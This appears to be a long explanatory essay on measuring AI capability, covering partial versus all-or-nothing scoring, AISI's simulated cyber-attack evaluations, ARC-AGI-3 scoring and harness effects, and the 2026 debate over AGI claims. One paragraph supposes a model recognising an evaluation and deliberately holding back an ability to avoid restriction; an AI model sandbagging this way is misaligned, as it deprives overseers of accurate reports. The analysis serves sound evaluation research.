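An all-or-nothing score measures what people want to know when a partly correct answer is useless, as with a password that has one wrong character or a proof that has a false step. If the accounts are worthless unless all 30 figures are right, the third model in the table produces useful accounts a fifth of the time and the fourth three quarters of the time. For anyone who needs finished accounts, that jump in capability is real and not a mirage, even if accuracy per figure has risen only gradually.

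In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies to critics that emergence matters because people can't easily predict it from smaller models' results. By that standard, a smooth score refutes a claim of emergence only if somebody can use it to predict in advance when models will start to complete the task.

Recent benchmarks for long tasks often give partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests models on long jobs at a computer, checks about 27 points in each job. It dropped the first version's pass-or-fail rule because that rule gave the same zero to a model that had made no progress and one that had missed only a final check. *Bank-World* (2026) reports both full passes and average credit on banking tasks, and some failures cut the credit to zero regardless of the rest of the work. That seems a sensible compromise for a bank, where one forbidden action can outweigh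 20 correct ones.

The two scores looked very different in a real case from 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average number of steps completed on a fixed computing budget rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No model had finished the attack, although the best single run reached 22 steps.

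Two months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks:

| With a larger budget | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Someone who counted only complete attacks would have seen zeros for a year and a half and then 30%. Step counts would have shown earlier that models could get halfway through an attack, which might already have made them useful to an attacker who could do the remaining steps by hand.

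However, the steps are not equally hard. If Claude Opus 4.6 were equally likely to fail at every step and stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply that it finished about 22% of its runs. The chance of seeing no finishes in ten runs would then be only about 9%. A few difficult steps probably held the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a later model that matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model that learns to get past one such step can gain many steps at once.

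Scoring may not explain the whole jump. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend in time horizons. The size of the gap is uncertain because both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks.

### What to plot beside the score

A jump in all-or-nothing scores is good evidence that models can now finish a task they rarely finished before, provided the test had enough attempts. It is evidence of a sudden change in the underlying skill only if partial-credit scores for the same outputs also break from their trend. Observers should plot both kinds of score together and mark the score expected from guessing.

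The partial-credit line is most useful for forecasting the strict score. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting the smooth score before the jump, predicting where the strict score should rise sharply, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. In the accounts example, the first three models made errors on 20%, 10% and 5% of the figures. If errors halve again, the next model will get 97.5% of figures right, and it will get all 30 right 47% of the time. A strict score near 47% would need no explanation beyond this steady fall in errors.

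The fourth model in the table scored 74% because its errors fell to a fifth instead of a half. Part of its leap therefore came from faster progress, if progress is measured by the drop in errors. But its gain in percentage points of accuracy was the smallest in the table, so here too, whether progress sped up depends on the scale.

If partial-credit scores do jump, further checks are needed before concluding that models have learned something new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, trying other prompts and looking for a change inside the model. Zhao and colleagues' results are also a reason to repeat the training with other random seeds. Outsiders can rarely retrain a large commercial model or look inside it, but they can usually count the steps it completed and note where it stopped, as AISI did.

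## How far does a result depend on how the test is run?

The number of steps a model completes also depends on the test conditions. In AISI's simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 got much further with a larger computing budget. The harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and repeated calls during a test, can make an even bigger difference. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another.

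### Games without instructions

The games are part of ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of benchmarks based on François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the series. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting.

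Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps the rest private and tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55.

The score for each level compares the model's moves with a human baseline:

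$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{model's moves}}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 moves. A model that takes 10 moves gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. At launch a level could score at most 100%, but the limit is now 115%, so a very efficient player can make up for one slow level. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first four can't score above 67%.

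Only moves count toward the score, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. It expects this limit to make a negligible difference, because finishing that slowly would earn only 4% (1/25). But a model stopped on level two never reaches the later levels, which count for most of the score, so one that learns slowly and then plays well would look much worse than it is. A model that finished every level within the limit would score at least 4% overall, so a lower score can't come from wasted moves alone.

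### Where the human line falls

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished it. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. But on the 25 public games, people completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

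The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so it also leaves out those who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level would get that score by taking 44% more moves than the baseline (1 / 1.44² = 0.48).

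Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts the human baseline much higher, at over 90%, but at least 58% of attempts in the public results must have scored below 90%. None of the public games has more than ten levels, and a player who misses only the last level of a ten-level game can't score above 82% (45/55). In a six-level game, the limit is 71% (15/21). A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, makes a similar complaint about the previous benchmark, whose leaderboard listed humans at 100%. The post argues that the technical paper implies about 53%.

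People's scores also depend on the test conditions. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had a reason to finish many games but no reason to save moves, and thinking for a long time left less of the session for other games. People paid to use few moves would probably have set a tougher baseline. Models aren't told the scoring rule either, but their thinking time carries no penalty.

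ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline used for scoring. The original baseline was the second-best human on each level, which sometimes rewarded a lucky early choice. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median human and raised the limit per level. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

The launch scores were so low that the models' order was unstable. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 is third with 0.25%. In the April version of the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more generous rule wouldn't lower a score, so something else about the test had probably changed as well.

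### From below 1% to 81%

Scores with the standard harness then rose quickly. The July figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| **March** | Four leading models | Below 1% |
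| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| **July** | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| **December** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

These scores are comparable only if the standard harness worked much the same way throughout. The squared formula makes progress look faster, because a model that halves its moves on the levels it finishes quadruples its score on them.

Most early explanations of the low scores concerned the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced the failures to three recurring reasoning errors. According to Alberto, ARC Prize later found that GPT-5.6 Sol usually understood how a game worked but couldn't turn that understanding into a plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues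 that the results depend on perception rather than planning.

### What the harness threw away

The 7.8% result puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company's researchers looked at the runs and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

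The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 squares, so only about 42 pictures would fit even at one character per square. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could delete the record of that level's start before a model reached the end.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With these settings, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, or from roughly a quarter of the average tester's estimated score to four fifths of it. It also produced only about a sixth as much text.

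The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The two scores come from different sets of games, because ARC Prize bases official scores on the semi-private set. It is also unclear which set is harder. The public games are easier according to the technical report but harder according to ARC Prize's testing policy. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

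Outside researchers can't easily settle the question. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model each game, uses the public games because ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use.

### Astra's two scores

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses memory features designed by the model's own developer, which preserve its private reasoning and summarise long records. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

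| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, more effort raised Astra's score and lowered the cost, since Astra needed fewer moves. Astra scored below the average tester's 48% at medium effort and above it at high effort, although the 48% is an estimate from different games.

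With the adapter, the effort setting hardly changed Astra's score. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, much of the adapter's benefit probably came from how it handles the record of the game. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences between the adapter scores could easily be luck.

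Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, but the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. A human tester who tried nine games in a session cost less than $20 per game, even with the bonus. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000. Every run in the table went over that, so none would have finished if ARC Prize had applied the limit strictly.

### Which score is the model's capability?

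ARC Prize originally argued for a bare harness because people can build their own intelligence into the software. In one of its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played a game and scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had built. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses help with games like those their designers have seen, but not with new ones. Chollet argues that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so a truly general system should too.

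This is a good argument against a harness that contains strategies for the games, but a much weaker one against a harness that only lets a model remember its own thoughts. ARC Prize says it wants the same procedure for people and AI, and human players don't forget their reasons after every move. Chollet accepted the distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings available to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

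The best remaining reason to publish the standard score is that it comes from running every model in the same harness. With provider adapters, the results also reflect differences between the companies' memory features. Faisal reports that in December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% with the standard harness, while with the adapters they scored 100% and 97.5%. The gap narrowed partly because scores can't exceed 100%.

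Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. Each row of this table keeps the model and the set of games the same:

| | Standard harness | With memory features |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (semi-private games, maximum effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Astra even with similar memory features, so much of the difference must come from the newer model. But Constantin rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because part of that improvement came from the harness rather than the model.

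If capability means what a system can do under suitable conditions, the adapter score is the better estimate of Astra's capability on these games. The features contain no hints about the puzzles, and developers can use them in real work. The standard score measures how well Astra performs when it can keep only its own notes. That score is useful for comparing models, but it understates what Astra can do.

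Even a score of 99.9% measures performance only on these games. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance, but repeats that saturating the benchmark is not "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Bringing out hidden ability

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the effort to bring out what a model can do, whether through prompts, tools or training. In an early example, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions. A GPT-3 model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of word problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. The model itself had not changed, so it must already have had the ability. If the threshold had been 50% on the first set, observers using the test without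 the added sentence would have wrongly concluded that the model could not reach it.

Reasoning models now reason step by step without being asked. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a technique that began outside the model and was later built into OpenAI's o1, and expects the best ideas in today's harnesses to be built in too. A rule that counts only what "the model alone" can do will therefore give different answers in different years, depending on which techniques developers have built in.

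Better tools can have a similar effect. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. New controls let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average AI cost fell from $164 to $13. If the controls made no difference, a gap this large in the success rate would occur only about 3% of the time. Anyone who tested Astra only with the original controls would have blamed the model for failures the controls caused.

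Strands Agents reports that its own open-source harness had an even larger effect, raising Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, because the company is promoting its product. The choice of games matters here too. ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Memory also helped the winner of ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition. Faisal says that Alexis Fox and colleagues let a model use code to search the complete history of what it had seen and done. Like OpenAI's settings, this method adds no knowledge of the rules, though the researchers developed it with the benchmark in mind.

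### Training for the test

Further training is harder to interpret because it can teach a new ability as well as reveal an existing one. *ARC-AGI-3* says that language models without training in step-by-step reasoning still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. Claude Opus 5, which has had such training, scores 97.5%. At least part of that difference is new ability, but it shows that an early test of a model can be a poor predictor of what the same kind of model will do after more training.

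Narrow training can also produce a false alarm. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize attributes the model's score to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, the model improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

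Systems built for a competition are a clearer case. In 2026 the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. A model with 76 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-3, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, higher than Astra's score with the standard harness. The two systems played different private games, but even if they had played the same ones, the higher score would be poor evidence that the Tufa Labs system was more capable in general.

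### When a model recognises the test

ARC Prize hides the name of the test from both people and models, but a model may recognise it anyway. While working on a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in the grid into ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen many ARC puzzles in training. A familiar kind of puzzle is a weaker test of how a model handles something new, though this evidence doesn't show that the model had memorised the answer.

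A result can also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a safety test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It might also hold back an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it. In that case a better harness may not raise the score, because the low score comes from the model's response to being tested, not from a lack of memory or tools.

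## Has human-level intelligence already been reached?

Even if testers could bring out everything a model can do, they would still have to decide how much ability counts as human-level intelligence. People disagree widely about that threshold. In 2026 several researchers and company leaders announced that AI had reached it, while others thought similar models lacked important abilities.

### The Turing test

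In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine is intelligent with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Turing meant the test to be very general, so the interrogator can ask about chess, arithmetic, poetry or anything else that people can discuss in writing.

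*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a simpler online version of the test, with one witness at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people to be human in only 66%. If the threshold for passing is fooling people half the time, GPT-4 came very close, but it fell well short of being as convincing as a person, which is also a reasonable threshold.

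Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used the full version with two witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with both a person and an AI system before deciding which was human. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games.

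Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like a shy 19-year-old who knows internet slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI system as the human this often:

| System | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5, with persona** | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| **LLaMA 3.1, with persona** | 56% | 45% | 65% |
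| **LLaMA 3.1, no persona** | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| **GPT-4.5, no persona** | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| **ELIZA** | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| **GPT-4o, no persona** | 21% | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat real people in both groups, by more than chance could explain. The other results depend on the criterion for passing and the number of games. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve in a small study. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games with online workers, close enough to half that the shortfall could be luck, so it passed. With the same win rate over 300 games, it would have failed.

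A model that can pass as a person when told how to do so seems to have that capability, though one could object that the people who wrote the persona prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen argue in reply that developers could train a model to behave that way without a prompt, and that the ease of changing a model's behaviour is part of what makes it so flexible.

Passing as human in these Turing test games is a narrower capability than Turing had in mind. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their judgements were among the most accurate when they decided a witness was human because it didn't know something, so a model sometimes had to hide its abilities to win. GPT-4o can write programs and answer university exam questions, yet it did no better than ELIZA, so the test can't be measuring general intelligence very well.

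Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They also argue that GPT-4.5 can't have won through simple tricks alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. The result is strong evidence that a model can impersonate someone in a short chat, which matters for fraud. A longer test, or one with expert interrogators or financial incentives for them, might have a different winner.

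Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the achievement barely made the news, although the Turing test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950.

### The chess precedent

People long treated chess as a proxy for thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess soon became much less important in discussions of intelligence.

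Chess had seemed a sensible proxy for intelligence because a person who plays at Kasparov's level can also learn other games, hold a conversation and plan a holiday. But engineers could build the chess ability without the others, and Deep Blue couldn't even have played draughts.

So a test that works on people may fail on machines, even if nobody cheats and the scoring is perfect. Deep Blue's success was obviously not a sign of human-level intelligence, since the machine did nothing except play chess. A misleading result is harder to recognise with language models, which can do thousands of things, some of them badly.

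### Three definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. It caught on in the 2000s as a name for the broad ability that chess programs lacked, but people have since defined it in several ways.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes it clear why the threshold matters, but "most" is ambiguous. If AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks in an economy, and those tasks earn 40% of all wages, it meets the definition when work is measured by number of tasks but not when it is measured by wages. The threshold may also move as AI improves. When machines can do a job cheaply, its price usually falls, so work that machines can't do makes up a larger share of economic value.

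The second definition comes from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and give each one a tenth of the total score, so 100% means AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models were as follows:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
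|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 would score 90% (36 of 40 points) on the first four abilities alone, and 27% (8 of 30) on the three kinds of memory alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

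Adding up the points lets a strength make up for a weakness. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5 would get zero because its memory score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes an alternative to adding the scores. Multiplying is probably more accurate for a worker who must learn a job over several months, since skill at mathematics can't make up for forgetting everything overnight.

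The zero for memory is open to dispute. Developers often work around a model's poor memory by giving it a long record to read or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of general ability. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it is a detail whether a system remembers by changing its internal values or by writing notes. He cares about whether it can learn from people and adapt to their needs.

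It is hard to say which aids should count. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also uses one ability to support another, and few people would disallow that. It is more useful to ask how well the notes work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the workarounds fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience, a claim researchers can test directly.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a third approach, "Levels of AGI". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. A pocket calculator performs at a superhuman level but can do almost nothing besides arithmetic, while early language models could attempt many tasks but often performed poorly. The scheme replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale based on percentiles of human performance. A "competent"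 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th.

### Compared with whom?

Percentiles show how wide the human range is. On the usual IQ scale, "human level" could mean any of these scores:

| Comparison | Score needed |
|---|---|
| **Average person** | 100 |
| **Top 10%** | 119 |
| **Top 1%** | 135 |
| **Best in a million** | 171 |

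A system that scored 125 would be above human level by the first two standards and below it by the other two.

The choice of group matters as much as the percentile. Most people can't translate Finnish at all, so even a terrible translation program beats the median adult. To be useful to a publisher, it has to match the median translator. The same is true of most paid work, which people specialise in because the average person would do it badly. An AI system can therefore beat the average person at almost every profession without being good enough to work in any of them.

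Requiring breadth raises the threshold again. Suppose a system must match the median person in each of ten abilities. If those abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass (0.5¹⁰). In reality, people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, about one person in 11 would pass, even though the threshold sounds like "as good as an average person".

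Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. Many university graduates would presumably score lower, and a deaf graduate would lose most of the points for auditory processing. That is acceptable for a list of what machines still can't do, but strange for a definition of general intelligence, since few would deny that a deaf graduate has it.

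The most demanding standard is matching the best person at each task. No human could meet it, because nobody is both the best surgeon and the best violinist. Yet many people now have something like this in mind when they talk about AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that they often mean what he would call superintelligence.

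*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows how an argument can switch between standards. It examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many individual tasks. The conclusion can follow if AGI means good results on a broad enough set of tasks, but not if it means having the adult's full range of abilities, since a system can do well on many tasks and still have serious gaps. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes it sound as if AI has met the second standard, when the evidence offered is only relevant to the first.

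### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person can do everything, and they don't require a system to think the way people do.

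In an account for the University of California, Johnson says that Chen and colleagues look for three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence of human-level intelligence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that the third can't be necessary because few humans reach it.

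They also answer several objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories too. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year.

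Their strongest point is about fairness. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they note that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this confuses performance on tests with intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible ability across many environments, including new ones, and that recent authors have weakened the definition. They argue that models trained for a benchmark may do much worse in slightly different conditions, and add that economic studies have found only modest effects from AI so far.

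They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about people. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

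This last example is persuasive, but it doesn't require looking beyond behaviour. The difference appeared as soon as the researchers tested models on uncertain cases, so the lesson may be to use better tests. The economic evidence is weaker, because businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology and one of the studies is a ten-year forecast. The argument about new situations has also weakened somewhat since February, because GPT-6 Astra went on to master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

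The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more general objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A giant look-up table, the case that divided Legg and Hutter's definition from Chollet's, could pass any typed test, and Maudlin says nobody would call it intelligent. He compares judging intelligence to judging fruit. A quick look is enough in a normal shop, but not if you know many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. In the same way, knowing that somebody is a human with an ordinary brain is relevant evidence, and using it isn't a bias.

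Maudlin is right that the same exam result can mean more for a person than for a machine, as with Deep Blue's chess. But his objection makes each test weaker evidence, not worthless. A model that passes one exam might have memorised it, but memorisation is a poor explanation for success on thousands of varied tasks, some of them new to everyone. The *Nature* article presents a lot of such evidence.

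Chen and colleagues have more trouble with the words "almost all" in their own definition. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as human bias. Even if physical tasks don't count, the models of early 2026 still failed at much ordinary office work. Chen and colleagues have a good case that those models had broad intelligence of some kind, but a much weaker case that the models could do almost everything an individual human can do.

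*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, points out a related slip from "general intelligence", an ordinary phrase that a reader might apply generously, to "artificial general intelligence". The latter has become the name of a milestone on which companies and governments base their plans.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Greg Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, the model before it or the one after, as ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reports. Brockman also said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there".

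Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and trained it on about 100,000 Nvidia processors. Huang had also announced AGI once before that year. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents. The claim could still be true, but someone who gives different reasons for the same milestone within a few months probably isn't applying a fixed test.

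AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. Brockman was fairly open about this in the Stratechery interview, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, which never came.

AGI Society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed. The many proposed tests include having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, having a machine earn a university degree, and having a machine hold ordinary jobs. No test is generally accepted, and nobody had run several of the important ones on Astra. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the Turing test.

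Astra's scores on current benchmarks varied widely. It got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't measure how far Astra is from human level. For example, its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is probably more than any one person could get, since the questions come from experts in many different fields.

Observers can also overestimate a system if they combine its achievements with those of another. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

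Whether Huang and Brockman were right depends on the definition they had in mind:

| Threshold | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|
| Passing as human in a five-minute chat | Yes, in 2025 |
| Expert results in several fields (Chen and colleagues) | Yes |
| Every ability of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 had not (57%) |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not |
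| Outperforming the best person at every task | No |

The fourth answer is based on the studies of real work, in which even very recent models fell short on whole projects. The third answer could have changed since 2025, because newer models are much better at reasoning and using images, but a change would also require solving the memory problem.

Some people would put the date even earlier. In a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because people could ask them to do things that nobody had trained them for. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. On this view, the models became general first, and later progress has been in how well they do things.

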